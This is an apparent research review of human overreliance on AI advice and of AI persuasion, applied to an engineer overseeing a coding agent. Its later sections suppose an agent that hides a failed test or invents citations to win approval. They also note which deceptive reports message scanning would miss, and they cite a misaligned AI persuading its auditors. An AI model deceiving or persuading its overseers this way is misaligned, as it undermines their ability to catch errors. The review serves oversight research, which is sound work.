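| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
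|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to rate the mammogram correctly, but they still got more than half wrong. Eloquence can't explain why they followed wrong suggestions, because the suggestions were just ratings on a standard scale. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have mattered more, since they earned the system a little authority.

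Experts also have less to gain from the advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggested diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but made no difference to specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of this benefit. An organisation that appoints experts as overseers should therefore expect them to approve fewer errors, but it may also benefit less from the AI.

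Some trials in more realistic conditions are more reassuring. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of a model's responses, a figure that would leave out any they failed to notice. The researchers found that cardiologists identified most of the fabrications, and that cardiologists and the model together made fewer errors. The cardiologists often described the fabrications as mild, and the model corrected itself when they asked about one, which makes it much easier to oversee than a model that defends its mistakes.

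*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* examined whether doctors copied a chatbot's assessments into their clinical notes. A classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying in that clinic, but it doesn't show how the doctors would have responded to an error planted in the chatbot's assessment.

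### How people come to accept errors

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how people come to accept a chatbot's errors. They recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people, recruited from two universities, as they worked with a chatbot that gave plausible false information. The participants ranked items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers then checked how much of the false information had affected the finished work, and looked for patterns of behaviour that went with it.

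The people who accepted more errors copied and pasted more. In the trip-planning task, they did so five or six times a minute, often pasting a whole paragraph unedited. When ranking survival items, they went back to the chatbot for each item, while the more careful participants read its answer once and then did the ranking themselves. When summarising the article, they scrolled quickly to obvious places and pasted long passages, while others made small corrections to particular words.

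Participants who read the task closely at the start tended to accept fewer errors. Several of them said they had formed a rough idea of the answer before using the chatbot.

The most worrying pattern for oversight was that nine participants doubted the survival ranking, went back to question the chatbot, and then accepted its answer anyway. One of the questions was "But there is no air on the moon?", a sound objection to taking matches. But the researchers had instructed the chatbot to defend its errors with convincing false reasons, and one participant wrote that it "convinced me". An engineer who correctly suspects that the retry code is unsafe could be talked out of it in the same way by asking the agent, so running the code would be a better check.

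Nine people is a very small sample, and the study found only a correlation between these behaviours and overreliance. Time pressure might lead people both to copy and paste a lot and to miss errors. Liu and colleagues raise this possibility because each task had a 15-minute limit.

### When people reject good advice

People also show algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer human judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is more accurate. In the experiments that popularised the term, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human.

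Physicians may also have rejected good AI advice in Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). The trial randomly gave half of its 50 physicians access to GPT-4 for diagnosing written cases. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. However, some physicians may have gained so little from the model because they asked it poor questions, not because they rejected good answers.

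The same people can reject correct AI advice and follow wrong advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them revise their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer 64.3% of the time, but when they were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up the right answer 35.4% of the time. The 35.4% figure is based on only 48 decisions, and it varied greatly with whether the physician thought the sources supported the AI's answer.

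Which mistake is more common seems to depend a lot on whether people already have their own answer. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that in earlier research on advice, people moved only about a third of the way from their own view towards the adviser's. Many participants had no view to defend on the film questions, whereas Chanda's physicians had just written down their answers and were fairly good at deciding when to change them.

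*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to verify. People's earlier experience with the system also matters. Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes, while Dratsch's radiologists began with ten correct suggestions. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and that people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

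Most of these factors make the payments engineer likely to trust the agent too much. The engineer hasn't formed a view of the nine files, can't check them in ten minutes, and may never hear about the faults that got through. A colleague who wrote the original retry code and watched the agent break it last month might well reject a good change.

### Paying, warning and deciding first

Raising the stakes has helped only modestly. In the film experiments, payment improved the accuracy of people using AI, but it stayed well below that of people working alone. Shaw and Nave's third experiment combined payment with feedback after each puzzle, and wrong advice still lowered accuracy. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable regardless of this intervention checked the automation more and made fewer errors,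 but an organisation can't create that feeling simply by ordering it.

Telling people to check the advice doesn't help much either. In another of Skitka's cockpit experiments, students followed wrong recommendations about as often whether or not their training said they must verify each one, the word "Verify" appeared beside it, or a second student helped monitor the instruments. Explaining the typical errors to them reduced the average number of wrong recommendations they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on how often they missed events that the aid failed to announce.

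A warning about a specific case may be more useful than a general one. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it wrong. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on three other language models' judgements. That group scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The method depends on the other models not repeating ChatGPT's mistakes.

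Cognitive forcing, a more demanding approach, makes people think before they can accept a system's advice. The most direct version asks them to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this version and two others, one that made people wait for the advice and one that showed it only on request. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the AI's recommendation and an explanation. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which is a serious drawback for a company that wants its staff to use them.

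Showing advice only on request is probably the weakest form of cognitive forcing when people have little idea of the answer. In the third film experiment, unpaid participants had to request the AI's advice, and on average they requested it for more than five of the six questions. Answering first gives people something to compare the advice with, but Chanda's physicians all answered first and still abandoned about a third of their right answers when the AI contradicted them. Liu and colleagues also warn that cognitive forcing adds mental effort and can lead people to reject good advice. The engineer could spend the first three minutes writing down what might go wrong with a payment retry, before opening the agent's page. That would make it easier to notice a danger the page leaves out, but would leave only seven minutes for the nine files.

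## Does sounding like an expert raise trust in wrong answers?

The engineer spends most of the ten minutes reading the agent's prose, but the experiments on wrong advice can't show how much that prose matters. Most of them compared people who had an AI's advice with people who had none, or right advice with wrong. Even ratings alone misled Dratsch's radiologists, so researchers need to separate the effect of how advice is presented from the effect of having AI advice at all.

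In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested the effects of AI authorship and references on trust separately, in an experiment with 4,927 US adults. Participants read answers to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules, taken from the AI summaries in Google's search results. Some participants learned that an AI had written the text, while others saw the same text as ordinary search results. On average, people trusted the text less when they thought it came from an AI. Adding reference links to the AI's answer raised trust in it.

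### Real and invented references

In Li and Aral's experiment, references raised trust about as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. The references also made people more willing to share the answer with a friend. The effect was larger among people with less education.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that citations raised people's trust in a chatbot's answers, but much less when the citations were random. In their experiment, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with no citations, one or five. For some participants, the researchers replaced the real citations with ones from other people's questions. Average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. In the researchers' statistical model, having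 citations added 0.39 points and making them random took away 0.27, leaving a gain of about 0.13, which is small enough to be chance.

The two experiments may have produced different results because the bad references were more obvious in one than in the other. Ding's participants could see a citation's web address by hovering over it, and an address about an unrelated subject looks wrong immediately. The references that language models invent are usually on topic, so they are harder to spot. However, participants checked the citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or just under 10%. They had less trust in the answers they checked, but they may have checked those answers because they already doubted them.

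*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), however, found that people adopted fewer of an AI's wrong answers when it gave sources. Participants answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI that was wrong half the time and sometimes gave clickable sources. The study measured which answers people chose, not how much they trusted the AI.

A smaller study in the same paper suggests why. Sixteen people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. They avoided a wrong answer from it 11 times, and in seven of those cases they had checked its sources. One participant asked how many grains of rice would sit on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and the participant accepted its answer until the sources showed it was wrong.

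A reference can therefore raise trust even if nobody opens it. It can also help a reader find the error, but only if it is real and relevant to the claim, and the reader has time to follow it. The payments engineer has two links to the database's documentation. Opening them might show whether the agent relied on an older version, but seeing them at the bottom of a tidy page might make the engineer feel there is no need.

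### Forty exam questions

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) considers an attacker who can change how an AI explains its answer but not the answer itself. For example, the attacker might take over software that passes on a financial assistant's explanations and rewrite them before the user sees them.

To study this threat, the researchers recruited 205 people from a US university and an online crowdwork site. Each participant saw 40 multiple-choice exam questions with an AI's answer and a short explanation. The answer was right for 10 questions and wrong for 30. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for each rating. A language model wrote the explanations to order, varying four features:

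| Feature | Options |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | plain statement, what-if case, deciding factors, analogy, step-by-step argument, stated uncertainty, reframing |
| Evidence | general reasoning, citations and statistics, equations or proofs (maths and logic only) |
| Tone | neutral, flattering, empathetic |
| Layout | plain text, visual emphasis |

One sample question is what keeps food out of the larynx when a person swallows. The AI answers that the epiglottis moves upward, but it actually folds down. The explanation includes sympathy for a reader overwhelmed by biology, a comparison of the epiglottis to a "smart lid", and a citation of a standard physiology textbook with its ISBN. A reader who half remembers the epiglottis from school could easily miss that "upward" is wrong.

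People's ratings depended on what they said they had gone by:

| Main reason for the rating | Share of wrong-answer ratings | Average trust, wrong answers | Average trust, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65% | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Own knowledge | 20% | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| View of AI in general | 14% | 4.03 | 3.98 |

People who went by the explanation trusted wrong answers about as much as right ones, and the gap of 0.06 could easily be chance. People who used their own knowledge gave right answers much higher ratings. Surprisingly, their average trust in wrong answers was hardly lower than everyone else's, though their ratings of those answers varied more and included more 1s and 2s.

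Education shows a similar pattern. Participants whose education ended with high school and those with master's degrees trusted wrong answers about equally, with average ratings of 4.37 and 4.38. The master's group trusted right answers more (4.97 against 4.63). Fan and colleagues describe less educated participants as more vulnerable because their ratings of right and wrong answers differed less. An organisation that chose educated overseers because of this result might reject fewer right answers but approve just as many wrong ones.

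The difficulty of the question mattered more. On easy questions, people gave wrong answers 3.69 and right ones 4.98. On hard questions the order reversed, with 4.73 for wrong answers and 4.53 for right ones. The subject mattered too:

| Subject | Average trust, wrong answers | Average trust, right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
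| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 |
| Maths and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

Fan and colleagues suggest that authoritative explanations work best where people expect facts and figures. Another possibility is that exam writers design wrong options to tempt people who half know the subject, so in medicine the right answer may look stranger to a layperson than the wrong ones.

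Participants' trust in an AI that was wrong three times out of four fell by an average of only 0.005 points per question, or about 0.2 points over the whole session.

### How much of this was the style?

Nobody in Fan's experiment had to act on an answer. A rating of 4.53 is slightly above the middle of the scale, and it doesn't show whether the person would have approved the answer, so we can't calculate a false positive rate from it.

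The near-tie between 4.53 and 4.59 is also less striking than it looks, because participants gave their reasons after seeing the answer. Those who recognised an answer as wrong would tend to say they had used their own knowledge, so the group that went by the explanation was left with many of the people who couldn't tell. Across all the ratings, whatever the reason given, right answers scored 0.37 points higher than wrong ones, so participants could tell them apart to some extent, though poorly.

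A more basic problem is that each answer, right or wrong, came with an argument for it, in the same range of styles. Readers trusted right and wrong answers equally, which shows that many of them couldn't tell a bad argument from a good one. It can't show that an expert style caused their trust, because they might have trusted an answer with no explanation just as much.

Comparing the styles with one another is a better test because the survey software assigned them at random. Citations and statistics earned more trust than general reasoning in nearly every subject. A neutral tone mostly earned more trust than flattery or empathy, especially in technical subjects. Fan and colleagues conclude that the most dangerous explanations resemble ordinary expert communication, and that mismatched styles, such as a formal proof in a flattering tone, sharply reduce trust.

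The evidence about particular combinations of features is much weaker. Fan and colleagues ranked the 126 possible combinations of the four features by how much more people trusted wrong answers than right ones. The top combination was a step-by-step argument with citations, a neutral tone and visual emphasis, for which wrong answers scored 0.91 points higher. But explanations with equations or proofs take five of the top ten places and all of the bottom ten. The researchers used these 42 combinations only for maths and logic, where participants rated just 162 right answers, or fewer than four per combination on average. Ratings in that subject varied so much that an average of four ratings would typically be off by almost a point.

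Many of these combinations could therefore be at the top or bottom of the list by chance. A neutral tone appears in six of the top ten and six of the bottom ten, so the ranking isn't evidence that a neutral tone makes an explanation persuasive. The advantage of citations is more credible because it appears across subjects and Li and Aral found it with a much larger sample.

### Friendly chatbots and false health advice

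Many chatbots are chatty. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a conversational manner makes false information more credible. The 477 participants were told they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each sent it one question from a list and received false information from either a more or a less conversational version. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

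People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the "negative machine heuristic", a quick assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. On their account, people are less likely to assume this about a chatbot that converses well, so it gains credibility by seeming less like a machine rather than by sounding like a specialist.

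The researchers also gave most participants a warning or a way to check the answer. Some saw a small warning icon. Others had a button that showed whether evidence supported the answer, and pressing it was either optional or required before continuing. The icon alone wasn't enough to lower trust, according to McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State article. Trust fell only among people who pressed the button. Nearly half of those with a verification option used it.

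People who chose to press the button may have been more doubtful to begin with. The compulsory button partly guards against this, because people had no choice about pressing it. Also, because all the information was false, the experiment can't show whether checking made people better at telling true from false or only more suspicious.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly, and recorded what people chose. Some participants had a neutral chatbot, while others had a warm one that gave the same answers, rewritten with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly closing line. Everyone could search the web, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited.

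The chatbot's warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would choose its wrong answer. It increased agreement with right answers by nearly as much, although that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth therefore seems to have made people more willing to agree with the chatbot in general, with little sign that it made them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Warmth had no detectable effect on how many questions people got right. People could agree with more wrong answers without getting fewer questions right, because each question had three wrong options and those who rejected the chatbot's choice could still pick another wrong one. The effect on agreement is only moderately well supported, because the researchers tested warmth against several outcomes and only this one reached significance.

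Warmth also had no detectable effect on whether people checked, which depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who generally trusted chatbots were less likely to check. An organisation could probably learn more about how its overseers check from their past reviews than from its agents' tone.

### Flattery and agreement

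Flattery did rather badly in Fan's experiment, but Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people trusted a sycophantic AI more (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*). Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user too much, and their study looked at one form of it, endorsing what the user has done. Across 11 language models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and it did so in 51% of cases from an online forum whose members had judged the user to be in the wrong.

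The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined being at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third, 800 people talked to an endorsing or disapproving AI about a real conflict from their own lives. Those who got the endorsing AI rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted the AI 6 to 9% more, depending on the kind of trust.

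One of the experiments varied warmth and endorsement separately. Endorsement influenced people, but a warm, human-like style had no overall effect on their trust or on how strongly they believed they were in the right.

This helps explain the apparent conflict with Fan's result. Fan's flattering explanations praised people for asking a great question, or for being right to consider it. The participants hadn't proposed an answer, so the AI had no opinion to agree with. Cheng's participants cared about whether they had behaved well, and the AI's replies endorsed their behavior. The comparisons also differed, because Fan compared flattery with a neutral tone while Cheng compared endorsement with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference in trust they found may therefore come from disapproval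 lowering trust, rather than endorsement raising it.

Both results could therefore be right. Compliments may do little to raise trust in an answer about physiology, while agreement raises trust when people have a view to defend. An agent would probably gain little trust by calling the payments engineer's question excellent. But if the engineer designed the original retry code, and the agent's page concludes that the design was sound and only a setting needs to change, the engineer may be much less inclined to look further. Many of Cheng's participants described the AI that agreed with them as "objective" or "fair", so the engineer might not notice the flattery.

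Cheng's participants judged their own conduct in personal conflicts, where "wrong" means that most people on a forum disapproved. We can only guess whether an engineer would respond the same way to an agent that praised a technical decision.

### Ratings and decisions

| Cue | What people reported | What people chose or did |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | More trust (Li and Aral, Ding and colleagues, Fan and colleagues) | Accepted fewer wrong answers when they could open the sources (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) |
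| Neutral tone | More trust than flattery or empathy (Fan and colleagues) | Not measured |
| Warm or conversational manner | More credibility (Liao and Sundar), or no overall effect on trust (Cheng and colleagues) | Agreed with more wrong answers (Yazan and colleagues) |
| Endorsing the user's actions | More trust, less willingness to make amends (Cheng and colleagues) | Apologised or admitted fault less often in messages they wrote (Cheng and colleagues) |

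Of these stylistic cues, citations have the best causal evidence for raising trust, at least among members of the public who don't check the answers they read. Only warmth has been shown to make people choose more wrong answers, and that result is fairly weak. None of these experiments counted how many wrong answers people accepted when the tone was neutral and expert, although such a test would come closest to the engineer's situation.

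Trust ratings are a poor substitute for counting the errors people accept, because a reply can gain trust without gaining influence. In one of Cheng's experiments, people trusted a reply more when they believed it came from a human rather than an AI, but it didn't change their judgement of the dispute any more. In the experiments with citations, sources raised trust, and sources that people could open also reduced the number of errors they accepted.

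The effects of style also seem small compared with the effect of having an AI at all. In the film experiments, access to an AI made "I don't know" answers rare, whereas citations added less than half a point on Ding's ten-point scale. The measures are too different to compare exactly, but the results suggest that rewriting an agent's reports in plainer language would remove only a modest part of the problem.

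Professionals may respond differently from the volunteers in these studies. Chanda's physicians, for example, seemed to treat the AI's sources as evidence to weigh. The engineer's company could encourage its reviewers to do the same by having each link open at the relevant passage and requiring them to open at least one before approving a change. This would take up part of the ten minutes, and it wouldn't help with claims the agent gave no link for.

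## How well do AI systems persuade people in conversation?

When a claim on the agent's page has no link, the engineer can check it most quickly by asking the agent, which can then answer each doubt as it comes up. Most large experiments on AI persuasion in conversation concern politics or charity. They show how strong AI persuasion has become, but not how well it would work on someone reviewing code.

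Until recently, AI systems persuaded people about as well as other people did. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) reports this as the average result of the seven studies from 2023 to 2025 pooled in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025). Newer models do better. Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026).

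### Debaters and canvassers

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with increasingly skilled people in four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy, such as raising the state pension age, from 0 to 100. They then chatted for about 14 minutes with an AI or a person who argued for the policy, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

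| Human persuaders | Who they were | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |
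| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the policies themselves, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could look up what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching didn't make them significantly more persuasive. Even the best of the 275 people in the first two experiments scored 4 points below the AI average.

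In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.4 pence and the AI by 17.2 pence. The stake was small, but the result shows that AI can influence actions as well as opinions. This is relevant to oversight because an overseer's approval is an action.

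The AI had an obvious advantage in speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did as well as the coached debaters, with a plausible range from 1.7 points worse to 1.6 points better. It made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants thought its arguments were weaker and felt they had learned less. They also felt less understood, but that drop was only about half as large.

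Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI was probably more persuasive because it could deliver more information. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims very closely predicted persuasion, and after adjusting for it, the researchers detected no remaining difference between AI and people. However, the speed limit changed reply length, delay and the number of claims all at once, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

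It matters for oversight whether people weighed the claims or were simply impressed by how many there were. An engineer who changes their mind after weighing 37 good reasons has learned something, while one who gives in because there are so many is responding to apparent authority. At 37 claims in 14 minutes, participants had about 23 seconds to read, consider and reply to each one, so few could have checked many of them.

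### More claims, more of them false

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports earlier experiments on what makes an AI more persuasive. In them, 19 models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. The biggest gains came from post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned from a large body of text. In one method, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift a person's opinion. The AI then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), except that the reward model learns from changes in people's opinions instead of their ratings of replies.

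Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. The best of eight prompts told the model to focus on facts and evidence. With that prompt, the model's persuasive effect was 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points it achieved when simply told to be persuasive. Telling the model to appeal to people's moral values made it less persuasive than the simple instruction did. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

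Each extra factual claim went with a gain of about 0.3 points. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, against 78% with other prompts. They also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive settings:

| | Average setting | Most persuasive settings |
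|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Factual claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives about one false claim in an average conversation and between six and seven in the most persuasive kind.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. A model pushed to produce many facts may run out of accurate ones. An engineer who asks such a model for more justification might therefore get a longer answer with a larger share of errors, even if nothing in its training rewarded lying.

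In experiments on conspiracy theories, however, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that an AI became much worse at promoting the theories when told to give only accurate information (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). The 3,996 American participants each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. When the AI was allowed to lie, it could substantially raise or lower people's belief, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth.

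The supply of true facts could explain both results. Most policy debates have plenty of true facts on both sides, so a model gains little by making up claims, whereas few true facts support a false conspiracy theory. A faulty code change is probably more like the conspiracy theory, because an agent would find it hard to argue that the change is safe without saying something untrue. Telling agents to state only what they can support should therefore help with honest mistakes, but it wouldn't restrain an agent that ignored the instruction.

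People the AI had argued towards a conspiracy theory found it more informative and collaborative than people it had argued away from one, and they also reported greater trust in AI. An organisation that asks its reviewers which agent is most helpful could therefore choose the one that is best at misleading them. Costello and colleagues also found that later corrections could undo the effect, but someone has to discover the error first.

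Researchers disagree about how much conversation adds to an AI's persuasiveness. Hackenburg et al. (2025) found that a conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message with one model and 52% more with another. Argyle et al. (2025) found little benefit from interaction or tailoring over a single generic message. Even in Hackenburg et al.'s experiments, the written message had about two thirds of the conversation's effect, so an engineer who reads an agent's messages without replying is still exposed to much of the persuasion.

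### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In all these experiments, the AI openly argued for something. A company or a misaligned AI might prefer to influence people without their noticing. To test whether this works, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states to use it for everyday tasks (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026).

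After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers gave one group's chatbot a hidden instruction to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The instruction applied for the next eight weeks, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other participants kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

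Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion on a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point (plausible range −1.6 to 3.7), while the one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale combining three questions, the hidden argument did have a statistically significant effect, but it was only about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

This comparison somewhat overstates the open conversation's advantage, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. In Hackenburg's 2025 experiments, only 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. If the effect on opinions about basic income faded at the same rate, the open conversation would still be about four times as effective.

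The hidden argument rarely came up and had little effect when it did. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the argument. Adjusting for those people only doubled the estimated effect, from 0.034 to 0.068 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few openings, but their views did not change more. When basic income came up, the chatbot usually wrote about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

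People in the group with the hidden instruction also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, though they trusted it about as much as the others did. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company may find it hard to persuade people both effectively and secretly just by changing a chatbot's instructions. They add that outsiders could detect such an attempt by giving the chatbot the same prompts over time and comparing its answers.

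These findings are good evidence against the fear that a chatbot could quietly reverse its users' political views. They are less reassuring about oversight, where the agent doesn't have to wait for the subject to come up. The engineer has asked for the change, has to decide on it, and will read about it anyway.

A smaller experiment within the same study comes closer to this situation. In the third week, before the hidden arguments about basic income began, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot had a concealed instruction to present social media more positively, while for the others it gave a balanced account. The slanted version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The effect was about five times that of the hidden arguments about basic income, although the two aren't strictly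 comparable because the subject and the questions were different.

Oversight also mixes open and hidden influence. The agent's page openly argues for approving the change, as the engineer expects. If the agent is being dishonest, it hides the fact that makes the argument wrong, such as the failed test. The open conversation in Velez's study is therefore a better model for oversight than the eight weeks of passing remarks. Comparing answers over time would also be less useful against a single lie in one report than against a slant that appears in thousands of conversations.

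### Do manipulative tactics work?

Akbulut and colleagues measured an AI system's attempts to manipulate people separately from its effects on them, because a system can try to manipulate people and fail, or persuade them without manipulation. Their nine experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India, who made choices about public policies, investment funds or food supplements. Some talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden goal and was instructed either to use manipulative tactics or to avoid deception. A control group read cards that argued for one side.

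The researchers looked for eight tactics: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning other people, casting doubt on a person's surroundings, casting doubt on their perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. In the conversations about policy, the model used at least one of them in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% without that instruction. The model generally changed more minds than the cards did in both conditions, but the researchers detected no difference between the two conditions.

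Results for the other two subjects were more mixed. Instructing the model to manipulate people reversed more of their preferences about supplements. On investments, it strengthened existing preferences in more people but didn't reverse significantly more. The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations, so nobody knows how much more manipulative the instruction made the model when it discussed supplements or investments.

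Change tended to be smaller in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and larger in those where it maligned others or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting, which would make those tactics look less effective than they are.

Attempts at manipulation didn't reliably predict success, which limits what a company can learn by scanning its agents' messages for manipulative language. Scanning for false urgency might catch an agent that lies about when the release closes, and scanning for pressure to conform might catch one that invents approval from senior colleagues. But the eight tactics don't include fabricated citations or false test results, which are the lies most likely to fit into a page of expert prose. An agent could also be very persuasive without using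 any of the eight.

### From voters to reviewers

Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned AI could persuade its auditors, but they didn't test this. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about research at the UK AI Security Institute, Gausen describes influence over people as a weak link in other risks, including loss of control over AI. The participants in these persuasion experiments were members of the public who had not been trained to look for faults in what the AI told them.

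Reviewers have some advantages over voters. They can often check a claim by running a test or opening a file, whereas no test can settle a political question such as whether Britain should keep its monarchy. They may also know more about the subject. In the first two of Hackenburg's 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people with relatively little knowledge of the issue and 5.4 among those with relatively more. The difference is small, and it concerns the AI's lead over human persuaders rather than its total effect.

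Reviewers always know they are dealing with an AI, but it is unclear whether this protects them. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), all participants chatted with an AI about matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded than those who believed they were talking to a person. They saw little point in trying to change an AI's mind. De Wynter and Yuan's participants, by contrast, became more critical when they suspected an AI was involved.

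Engineers have a better reason to argue than Tomaino's participants did, because an agent that accepts an objection can rewrite the code. They may also resist more if they have a specific reason for suspicion. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against their side made it less persuasive. Because the AI was correcting people's mistakes, a similar warning could also lead reviewers to reject sound changes.

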